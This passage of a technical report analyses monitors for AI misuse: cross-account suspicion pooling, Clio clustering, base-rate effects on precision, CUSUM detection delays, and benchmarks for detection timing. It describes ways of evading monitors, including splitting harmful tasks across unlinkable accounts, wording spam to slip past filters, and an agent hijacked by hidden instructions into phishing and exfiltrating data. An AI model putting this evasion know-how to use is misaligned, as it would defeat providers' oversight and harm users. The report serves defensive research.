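Results also vary widely between campaigns. The best graph network's F1 was 0.81 on two campaigns and 0.06 on the smallest, although it classified about 95% of events correctly in every case. The gap arose mostly because each campaign's events were mixed with all the harmless test events, so when a campaign was small, false alarms far outnumbered correct flags. For the smallest campaign, an F1 of 0.06 means that only about 3% of the flags were right, unless the network missed nearly all of the attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid F1 because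 it depends on how common misuse is, and real misuse is much rarer than misuse in a test set.

These scores, like Magnet's, come from a detector trained on known attacks. Mehta and colleagues split the data at random, so variations of the same campaign could appear in both training and testing. To test detection of new misuse, they would have needed to keep whole campaigns out of the training data.

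### Pooling suspicion across accounts

The methods described so far depend on knowing which sessions belong to the same person, or on finding something concrete that the sessions share. Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor doesn't require information about who owns each account. It groups similar requests across accounts and adds up the suspicion within each group.

The monitor handles each new request in four steps:

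1. An ordinary language-model monitor reads the request in its own context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the context into an embedding.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster, which is roughly the average embedding of the requests in it. If the request is close enough to one, it joins that cluster and shifts the centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
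4. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or its cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions, a second language-model call reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has gathered enough suspicion when its highest few scores add up to more than a set limit. Here is an invented example in which the monitor adds the three highest scores and the limit is 1.1:

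| Account | Request | Suspicion | Cluster | Total for that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A friendly message that mentions investment returns | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| B | A recipe for lentil soup | 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 |
| C | A friendly message that mentions investment returns | 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | A friendly message that mentions investment returns | 0.45 | 1 | 1.20, so the second reading takes place |

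If the ordinary monitor blocked only requests that scored above 0.7, it would allow all four. The stateful monitor examines D's request together with A's and C's, and might flag the three as part of a scam.

The clusters make this fast enough for live traffic. Comparing each new request with a million stored conversations would be slow, and reclustering them all each time would be far slower. If the conversations fall into 5,000 clusters, the monitor makes only 5,000 comparisons per request. Few requests reach the second reading, and Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

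The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic. The attackers were AI agents working on puzzles from security contests. One agent directed the work and others did the separate pieces. They hid these attacks among harmless conversations from public collections of coding and web-browsing sessions, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

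| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false-positive rate, pooling evidence caught about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns in the heavier traffic. To catch 85% of them, the stateful monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard one. This is a real improvement, and the evidence for it is more convincing than a comparison at a single setting. Even so, refusing 1.47% of the 27,200 harmless conversations in one simulated stream means 400 refusals. Misuse on a real service would probably be much rarer than one conversation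 in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

They also measured time to detection, which few of the other studies do. At the setting with 4.30% false positives, the stateful monitor reduced it from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, about a third. But the measure counts a missed campaign as detected at its end. The stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the standard monitor 68.3%, so some of the reduction comes from catching more campaigns, and it isn't clear how much sooner the stateful monitor flagged the ones that both caught. Timing is difficult even within a single agent run. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups, and all were poor at identifying where harm began when a user had split it into pieces.

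The result also does not show that the monitor detects misuse earlier than fixed rules would. The standard monitor was itself a language model, which can recognize misuse that no one has written a rule for. It is probably harder to beat than a list of blocked phrases, but a provider's rules might also include limits on linked accounts or payment cards, and the experiment did not test any such limits.

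The monitor's first score measures how harmful a request looks, and unusual but harmless requests should score low, so the monitor isn't really an anomaly detector either. Relying on this score limits the misuse it can find. The garden shop's scam messages scored 0.06 at most, so the three highest scores in a cluster of such messages would add up to at most 0.18, even if a thousand accounts had sent them. The monitor would group the messages correctly but never examine them, because it depends on the first score being at least slightly raised.

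Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found two faults. Requests from the same attack were sometimes put in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second reading, so the final version considers several related clusters at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious examples.

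In testing, the monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks that didn't involve dividing up a task, because the testers kept trying variations of the same trick in new sessions and under new user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation helped at first and then made no further difference. Repeated attempts may be a more dependable source of evidence than deliberately scattered tasks, since someone still looking for a jailbreak that works has to keep trying.

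Pooling suspicion can harm innocent users, who may be refused partly because of what strangers have asked. A security teacher preparing a class exercise might write a request much like an attacker's and end up in the same cluster. The second reading is meant to tell them apart, but Brown and colleagues warn that their deliberately cautious policy may block legitimate defensive work. The provider also has to store and compare text from different customers, which an agreement not to retain data could rule out. Some mistakes are unavoidable when a provider cannot link accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that one misuser pooling answers from several accounts can then leave the same records as several unrelated users.

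### Clusters that nobody was looking for

Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarizing how people use Claude, also groups similar conversations, but it doesn't start from a suspicion score (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarizes some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them using k-means, which picks a set of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A language model then gives each cluster a title and description, and arranges thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings.

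An analyst can browse the resulting map without knowing what to look for. They can colour it by the proportion of refusals, for instance, or zoom in on a small group with an odd title. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio is also cheap enough to run often, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Clio's best-known discovery was a spam network. It appeared as a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and a blogger might make the same request. Staff investigated the accounts, decided that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

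Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, based on interviews with the Clio team, reports that common uses sit close together on Clio's map, while rare ones can appear as separate islands. The spam accounts formed one of these islands because they did almost nothing except ask for keywords in the same peculiar way. Anthropic already had lists of words that spammers use and classifiers trained to recognize spam, but the accounts had apparently worded their requests to avoid the normal filters. "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine," Miles McCain, one of Clio's creators, told Platformer, but it became a problem when many accounts did it for free.

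This is the strongest evidence in this section that a provider can find misuse without first describing it. The case involved real users and was found even though rules were already in place. Clio also groups text by meaning, so rewording each message is not enough to break up a cluster. Clio might well have grouped AkiraBot's spam messages, even though each one was unique.

The evidence has large gaps. It comes from Anthropic, which chose the example, and Tamkin and colleagues don't report how long the spammers had been active, how much spam they had produced, or how many suspicious-looking clusters turned out to be harmless. We know that Clio found something the rules had missed, but we can't measure the lead time. The discovery also depended on an analyst noticing the cluster and investigators deciding that it was abuse. They had to make that judgment because students working on a marketing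 assignment could also have produced a cluster of accounts that all wanted keywords for the same product.

Anthropic found two other groups with Clio in a similar way. In one, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. In the other, a few accounts with very heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic has also used Clio to look for new kinds of harm at times when it expected surprises. Staff browsed clusters of relevant conversations after the October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy already prohibited.

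Clio can also improve the provider's other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements revealed errors to fix. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or the combat statistics of a Dungeons & Dragons character. This may be the most practical use of clustering for early detection, because once it finds a new pattern, the provider can write a rule or train a classifier that catches the next case at the first request.

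Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts in a suspicious cluster. Clio's clusters can have misleading titles or include people who don't belong in them, so Tamkin and colleagues treat them as leads to investigate. Investigating them first makes Clio slower than Brown and colleagues' monitor, which can block a request immediately.

Clio also finds patterns only when they recur across many conversations, so it can miss a single extreme case, however harmful. A gang running romance scams from hundreds of accounts might show up as a distinct cluster of messages to widowers, but Clio would probably group the lone scammer in the garden shop's account with the much larger number of people who wanted help with a friendly letter.

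## Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and the provider has to decide how high a score warrants action. The choice matters because honest users of a large service so heavily outnumber misusers that wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who misuse it. Its detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 80 of those 100 accounts, along with 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999. Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are correct, so precision is about 0.8%.

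If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. This table keeps recall at 80%:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
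| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

The false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.008%, or one honest account in 12,500, for half the flags to be right. Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 misusers but still flagged 1% of honest accounts would have a precision of 1%. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false flags also lowers recall, so the later rows are optimistic.

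*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

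Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught all 20 of those records, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right. He doubted that even rules written for specific kinds of attack could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions. This calculation is therefore not a reason to prefer fixed rules to anomaly detectors, since both need the same low false-positive rate.

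False-positive rates this low may be achievable on some machine logs. *HIDBench* (2026), which tests how well language models find intrusions in computers' own logs, reports an average false-positive rate of 0.008% and a precision of 89% on one dataset. The same false-positive rate gives a precision of only 50% in the invented case, so attacks were presumably more common in the HIDBench dataset. The models did worse on more complex datasets, and the behavior of a chatbot's customers is probably harder to predict than that of a computer.

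A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without its unit. If the 1% applies to each account each day, and errors on different days are independent, the detector will wrongly flag about 26% of honest accounts at least once in 30 days.

### Why test results don't carry over to live traffic

Researchers often test a detector on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which makes precision look far higher than it would be on a real service. One example is Magnet, which tracks what a user has obtained across sessions. Isak and Dressman call their test set of 336 scenarios balanced but don't give the exact split. It was very likely 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, because that split reproduces all the precision, recall and F1 scores they publish.

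On that split, Magnet caught 126 attacks and wrongly flagged six harmless cases, for a precision of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3.6%. On the service with 100 misusers among a million accounts, the same detection and false-positive rates would produce 75 correct flags and about 35,700 false ones. Precision would fall to 0.2% because the service has 9,999 honest users for every misuser, instead of one.

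I would not take the 0.2% precision as a forecast for Magnet. Six false alarms in 168 harmless cases are consistent with a true false-alarm rate between about 1.6% and 7.6%. Some of the harmless cases were failed attacks, which probably look more suspicious than ordinary conversations, so the rate on live traffic could be much lower. It could also rise over time, because Magnet never removes anything from a user's list. But even a false-alarm rate of 1.6% would leave precision below 0.5%.

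A test with no false flags can be misleading too. If a detector raises no false flags on n harmless cases, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.008%, a provider would need to test about 37,500 harmless cases without a false flag.

The problem is widespread in research on AI agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. The paper covers agents hijacked by instructions hidden in what they read, rather than misuse by users, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

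Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors. One ranked attacks above harmless runs well, with an AUC of 0.879. AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but precision, the share of alerts that are correct, does. When 2% of runs were attacks, this detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. When 0.1% were attacks, precision fell to 0.4%.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless activity being monitored. The same detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those designed to be difficult. With attacks still at 2%, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A provider with many security researchers as customers should therefore expect more false alarms than one that mostly serves retailers.

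A false-positive rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in one collection and 31.3% in another, which included the difficult ones.

Thresholds can also stop working when a service changes. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, as if the agents had switched to unfamiliar ones, the false-positive rate of the detector with the 0.879 AUC rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. Moving the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal does not guarantee that a detector will work as before. When the researchers tried this on subject areas that the detectors had not trained on, the first detector still wrongly flagged 22% to 31% of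 harmless runs, and a second one's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

### Estimating how common misuse is

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is hypothetical, and precision is almost proportional to it. At a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is 7.4% if one account in 1,000 is misusing the service and 0.08% if one in 100,000 is. The rates in the studies above were not measured on real services either. Axelsson chose two intrusions a day because it seemed reasonable, and Abbasi and colleagues started their range at 1% because they had too little test data to go lower.

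A provider can't calculate the base rate from its list of banned accounts, because the list leaves out misusers it didn't catch. It could investigate a random sample, but if 1 in 10,000 accounts belonged to a misuser, a sample of 10,000 would contain one such account on average and none 37% of the time. It could also sample suspicious accounts more heavily and weight the results to compensate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that very uneven weights make the estimate less precise.

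The people or models that label the sample also make mistakes. If the true rate is θ, and the labeller has recall r and false-positive rate f, the measured rate is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true violation rate θ is 0.01%, the labeller's recall r is 90% and its false positive rate f is 0.1%. The measured rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and nearly all of it is labelling error. The paper makes the general point that when violations are rare, the labeller's false positives matter much more than the violations it misses.

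If the provider knows r and f, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

But the provider has to know f very accurately. If it believed f was 0.11% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected estimate would be slightly below zero. In the paper's setting, the labeller's false positives were usually borderline content, so even an inflated figure reflected content users might dislike. That is less reassuring for a provider deciding whether to accuse someone of fraud.

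A provider can estimate the precision of a running detector without knowing the base rate, by investigating a random sample of its flags and counting how many are correct. If 1% of the sample is correct and the detector has raised 10,000 flags, it has caught about 100 misusers. The provider can't estimate recall this way, because the sample includes no accounts that the detector didn't flag.

### What fewer false alarms cost in time

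A stricter threshold delays the alarm, because the detector has to wait for more evidence. For a CUSUM, which adds up a user's daily departures from normal, the standard approximation is

average delay ≈ ln(A) / D

A is the average number of observations between false alarms for one honest user, and D is the average evidence in each observation once misuse has begun. To keep false alarms as rare as one in A observations, the detector must collect ln(A) units of evidence before it raises an alarm. Each observation supplies D units on average, so detection takes about ln(A)/D observations after misuse begins. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives this explanation, applying the theory to the moment when a language model starts making things up.

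D is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define it as

D = ∫ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) dx

Here f₀ is the probability distribution of the user's normal activity, and f₁ is the distribution during misuse. The ratio f₁/f₀ measures how much more likely misuse is than normal use to produce a given observation. Its logarithm is evidence that the detector can add up from day to day, and the integral averages that evidence over the observations expected during misuse. If misuse looks exactly like normal use, D is zero and waiting longer doesn't help detect it.

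Suppose a user's daily z-scores follow a bell curve, and misuse raises their average from zero to δ. The evidence from one day is then δ(z − δ/2), which is proportional to z − k, the amount a CUSUM adds each day, when k is set to half the shift. During misuse z averages δ, so the average evidence per day, D, is δ²/2. Reducing the shift from one standard deviation to half of one lowers D from 0.5 to 0.125 units a day.

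If the provider accepts one false alarm per 10,000 user-days, ln(A) is 9.2. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation therefore takes about 18 days, and detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 74. With a million users, this setting produces about 100 false alarms a day.

The approximation is too pessimistic at this setting, because it is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays much more precisely. This table applies their results to daily counts:

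| One false alarm per | False alarms a day among a million users | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 user-days | 10,000 | 5.9 days | 14.4 days | 56 days |
| 1,000 user-days | 1,000 | 10.3 days | 30.6 days | 243 days |
| 10,000 user-days | 100 | 14.8 days | 48.6 days | 605 days |

The approximation is better at predicting how much delay a stricter threshold adds. Cutting false alarms tenfold should add ln(10)/D days, which is 4.6 days for the largest shift and 18.4 for the middle one. In the last two rows of the table, the increases are 4.6 and 18.1 days. So going from 100 false alarms a day to one would add about nine days for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 days for a shift of half a standard deviation.

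For blatant misuse, the trade is much better. In the earlier example of an account that went from 40 requests a day to 56, the shift was two standard deviations. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a formula by Siegmund that gives the average time to an alarm for any k and h:

average time = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where b = h + 1.166 and Δ is the shift minus k. Setting the shift to zero gives the time between false alarms. With k = 1, as before, the results are:

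| Alarm limit h | Average delay | False alarms a day among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 days | 65 |
| 5 | 5.7 days | 9 |
| 6 | 6.7 days | 1 |

Setting the threshold high enough to delay fraud detection by two days eliminates nearly all the false alarms. I expect most providers to accept that delay for romance scams, which take weeks to develop, but not for an agent that can copy a whole customer database in an hour.

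A better algorithm can't avoid this trade-off. Xie and colleagues explain that, as false alarms become rarer, no detector can beat ln(A)/D by more than a negligible proportion. To detect misuse substantially sooner without more false alarms, the provider needs to monitor something that changes more when misuse begins, such as the subject of a user's messages instead of their number.

All these figures depend on assumptions that will often be wrong for real users. The theory assumes that each day is independent, but busy days tend to come in runs, which raise a CUSUM as sustained misuse would. It also assumes that the provider knows what both normal use and misuse look like, and that misuse begins at full strength and continues. Someone who finishes in a week will usually escape a detector that takes 15 days. In one respect, though, the delays are worst cases, because they are calculated as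 if the CUSUM was at zero when the misuse began.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that limiting the false alarms for each user doesn't limit the share of flags that are false. A hundred false alarms a day would be tolerable if there were also a thousand correct ones, but not if there were only one correct one. The paper develops a method that limits this share directly, even when users' activity is related. However, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, notes that such guarantees can delay detection. Under one strict version, the threshold rises over time, so someone who starts misusing the AI after a long period of legitimate use may take much longer to detect.

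### Reducing false alarms

One remedy is to run a lightweight filter on every account and a more resource-intensive check on the accounts it flags. In the invented case, the filter would flag 10,079 accounts, so the second check would run on only about 1% of the total. If it confirmed 90% of the misusers and 1% of the honest accounts among those, it would leave 72 correct flags and 100 false ones, raising precision from 0.8% to 42%.

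AI companies already use this design. Isak and Dressman describe Constitutional Classifiers++, a defence against jailbreaks in which a light model checks each new message in the context of the conversation and passes suspicious cases to a heavier one.

The 1% error rate for the second check is probably too low, though. Honest accounts reach that check because they already look odd, so they are harder to clear than average ones. If the check wrongly confirmed 10% of them, precision would be only 6.7%. The second check also can't recover misuse that the filter has discarded, so the filter may have to be as loose as CrowdStrike's, which needed to keep 20% of events.

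The provider can also raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same account. If each detector has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, both will flag 64 misusers and 100 honest accounts. Precision is then 39%, but the provider misses 16 misusers whom a single detector would have caught.

Two detectors rarely make fully independent errors. The garden shop's night of catalogue translations would set off both the volume and unusual-hours alarms for the same innocent reason. If the second detector wrongly flagged 20% of the honest accounts that the first did, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would fall to 3%. A change of subject and a payment card from a banned account would be a better pair of signals, because an honest reason for one rarely explains the other.

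Strictly requiring signals to agree also misses misuse that affects only one signal, as the shop's scam did. Adding up the evidence avoids this, because a large shift in one signal can raise the alarm alone. When signals are independent, their values of D add, so using two signals that each shift by one standard deviation roughly halves the delay compared with using one.

Repeated alerts on one account can be further evidence of misuse. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alert is too costly when hackers are a small share of users, but that ignoring alerts makes a detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting for a second alert would filter out many chance errors, but it wouldn't clear an honest customer whose unusual job triggers the detector every day.

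Finally, the provider can set different thresholds for different harms. Let p be the probability that a particular account is misusing the service, L the loss if the provider fails to flag a misuser, and C the cost of flagging an honest user. Flagging is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a spammer is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the provider should flag accounts that are more than 10% likely to be spamming. If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold drops to 0.1%. A precision of 0.8% might then be acceptable, although accounts that only just pass the threshold are less likely to be attackers than the average flagged account.

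The costs are hard to estimate, and the worst kinds of misuse are probably the rarest. If only one account in a million were planning such an attack, the detector in the invented case would have a precision of 0.008%, well below even the 0.1% limit. An anomaly score also doesn't identify the harm, so the provider would need a classifier or a person to decide which threshold applies.

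## Testing whether a detector is earlier than the rules

Once a provider has set the detector's alarm threshold, it can test whether the detector flags misuse sooner than its fixed rules do. The safest way is to use past logs where investigators have already worked out which users misused the service and when each one started.

### Replaying past logs

Suppose the provider replays its logs from January to June, feeding the detector each record in order and noting when each account's score first passes the threshold. At each point, the detector may use only what the provider knew at the time. If someone paid with a stolen card on 3 March and the bank reported it on 20 April, the detector mustn't use that report until 20 April. The baseline and threshold for 3 March must also come from earlier activity. If the detector uses a language model whose training data run to the end of the year, those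 data may include news reports about a scam that nobody had noticed in March.

The provider should also apply each rule only from the date it took effect, so that the rules don't benefit from hindsight. This requires a dated history of the rules.

Both methods should also wrongly flag the same share of honest users. Many rules have no threshold to adjust, so it's usually easier to adjust the detector. If the rules wrongly flag 0.05% of honest accounts a month, the provider can use earlier logs to find the detector threshold that gives the same rate.

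When a rule caught a misuser, the provider probably closed the account, which ended the real log. If the detector hadn't flagged the account by then, replaying the log shows that the rule came first, but not how much later the detector would have flagged it. The replay also can't show how the misuser would have responded to an earlier flag, perhaps by opening a new account.

### Delays, misses and harm

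The provider then compares the two times to detection for each case. A case that one method never flags has no time to detection for that method. Leaving such cases out favors a detector that catches only easy cases, and counting them as infinitely late makes the average infinite. Brown and colleagues counted a missed case as detected at the end of the record, which keeps the average finite but makes the result depend on when the record ends.

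In this invented example, five schemes begin on the first day of a 90-day replay. A missed scheme counts as 90 days.

| Scheme | Loss per day | Days until the rules flag it | Days until the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake product reviews | $10 | Never (90) | 10 |
| Romance scam | $500 | 4 | 6 |
| Phishing | $2,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Fake invoices | $1,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Theft of customer data | $1,000 | 3 | 8 |
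| **Average delay** | | 20 | 6.4 |
| **Median delay** | | 3 | 6 |
| **Total loss before the flags** | | $9,900 | $22,100 |

The rules were first in four of the five cases, but the detector looks three times as fast on average. Its whole advantage comes from the fake reviews, which did very little harm. If the replay had lasted 180 days, the rules' average would have risen to 38 days without any change in what they caught.

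The rules did better than the detector on both the median and the losses. If nobody had intervened, the five schemes would have cost $405,900 over the 90 days. The rules would have prevented $396,000 of that and the detector $383,800, assuming a flag stops the harm at once.

The median can mislead too. If the fake reviews had cost $10,000 a day, the median delays would be the same, but the losses would be $909,000 with the rules and $122,000 with the detector. Harm prevented is therefore the best single measure when the provider can estimate it, although it's hard to estimate the daily harm in dollars from something like sexual images of a classmate. A simpler alternative is to report the share of cases flagged by each day. By day 3, the rules had flagged three of the five schemes and the detector had flagged one. By day 10, the rules had flagged four and the detector had flagged all five.

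A provider will probably keep its rules when it adds a detector, so it should also compare the rules alone with the two together. Together they would have cut the losses to $9,100, only $800 less than with the rules alone. The provider should weigh that $800 against the detector's extra false alarms. It should also check how much it would save by tightening the rules until they caused as many extra false alarms as the detector.

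### Early risk detection error

Researchers who look for signs of depression in social media posts face a similar problem. In eRisk, a series of evaluations that began in 2017, a system reads what people write on Reddit in time order and decides when, if ever, to flag each person. Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, proposed the measure that eRisk adopted, the early risk detection error (ERDE). It assigns a cost to each person:

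| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The system flags someone who isn't depressed | c_fp |
| It never flags someone who is depressed | c_fn, usually 1 |
| It flags someone who is depressed after k posts | c_tp × L(k) |
| It never flags someone who isn't depressed | 0 |

L(k) is the penalty for delay:

L(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o))

ERDE is the average penalty across all users, so a lower score is better. If late detection has severe consequences, Losada and Crestani recommend setting c_tp equal to c_fn, so that a very late flag gets the same penalty as a miss.

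The number o sets when the penalty rises fastest, and the rise is steep. With o at 50, the penalty for a flag is almost zero after 8 posts, 0.007 after 45, 0.5 after 50 and 0.99 after 55. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) therefore describes o as a deadline. ERDE can show whether a detector was in time, but the penalty is almost the same for a flag after 8 posts as for one after 40.

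Another measure, latency-weighted F1, multiplies the ordinary F1 score by a speed factor based on the median delay of correct flags. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) presents it as a way to overcome ERDE's limitations.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) reports this year's eRisk results for several versions of one system, so we can compare the two measures on them. The system receives one discussion thread per round.

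| Version | Median round of alert | F1 | Speed | Latency-weighted F1 | ERDE, with o at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that falls over time | 14 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Learned timing | 8 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The slower version has the higher F1, but the faster one scores slightly better when speed is included. The faster version also has a better ERDE score, probably because the slower one lowers its threshold after round 50, so some of its correct alerts came after the deadline and counted as misses. The difference in typical delay has little effect, since ERDE penalises alerts at rounds 8 and 14 almost equally.

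ERDE would need changes before a provider could use it to evaluate misuse detectors. An account may be used honestly for a year before someone uses it for fraud, so the provider should count k from the first act of misuse. Fifty requests could also take a shopkeeper four days and an AI agent one minute. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests giving each person a deadline based on their behaviour. A provider might do better to set deadlines by type of harm, allowing much less time for data theft than for a romance scam.

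The penalty for a false alarm, c_fp, needs even more care. Losada and Crestani suggest setting it to the share of positive cases in the data, and eRisk's pilot task did so, using 0.129. On a service with 100 misusers among a million accounts, c_fp would be 0.0001, so about 10,000 false flags would carry the same penalty as one missed misuser. A detector that flagged every account at its first request would score slightly better than one that flagged none.

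Fixing the false-positive rate avoids this problem. *Cogniscope* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for spotting early signs of cognitive risk, fixes it at 1%, 5% and 10%. Its detectors use only a person's record up to a given day, and it counts the days from the simulated onset to the first positive detection. This method is close to the replay test described above. However, even a 1% false-positive rate would be too high for a large AI service.

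### The harm window

ERDE has a deadline but no earliest acceptable time, so it gives full credit for flagging a future misuser who has done nothing wrong yet. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues gives credit only if a monitor's first flag falls inside a harm window. The window opens when an AI agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall harmful goal.

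In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords, logs in to a company's portal, and emails the company's financial data to the attacker at message 68. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. In 1,164 of them, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and half of these also mix in unrelated harmless requests. Another 1,881 show an agent obeying instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email. These are attacks on the user rather than misuse by the user. The rest are harmless or show the agent refusing.

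The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, all based on language models or trained safety classifiers. Some judged how harmful the conversation was (content-framed), and others judged what the agent was doing (action-framed). The best action-framed monitors were good at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.95 on split-up misuse and 0.99 on hidden instructions. The main content-framed monitor scored 0.52 on hidden instructions, barely better than chance.

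AUC doesn't depend on when the flag comes. This table shows how four monitors did on split-up misuse, with the false-positive rate limited to 10%:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes picked out by another model call | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
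| The latest action alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |

Even the third monitor, the best of those run on the main model, put its first flag in the window only half the time. That figure is optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold on the test data. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, the first flag fell inside the window in 38% of transcripts, came too early in 52% and came too late in 2%. The monitor missed the other 8%.

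The monitors' main problem was flagging too early, but some of those flags would have been useful. Of 21 early flags that the researchers examined, 18 were for preparation for harm, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. A provider might want to know about the phishing email at message 14. The harm window best suits a monitor that automatically stops the agent, and it probably undervalues one that only refers activity to a person for review.

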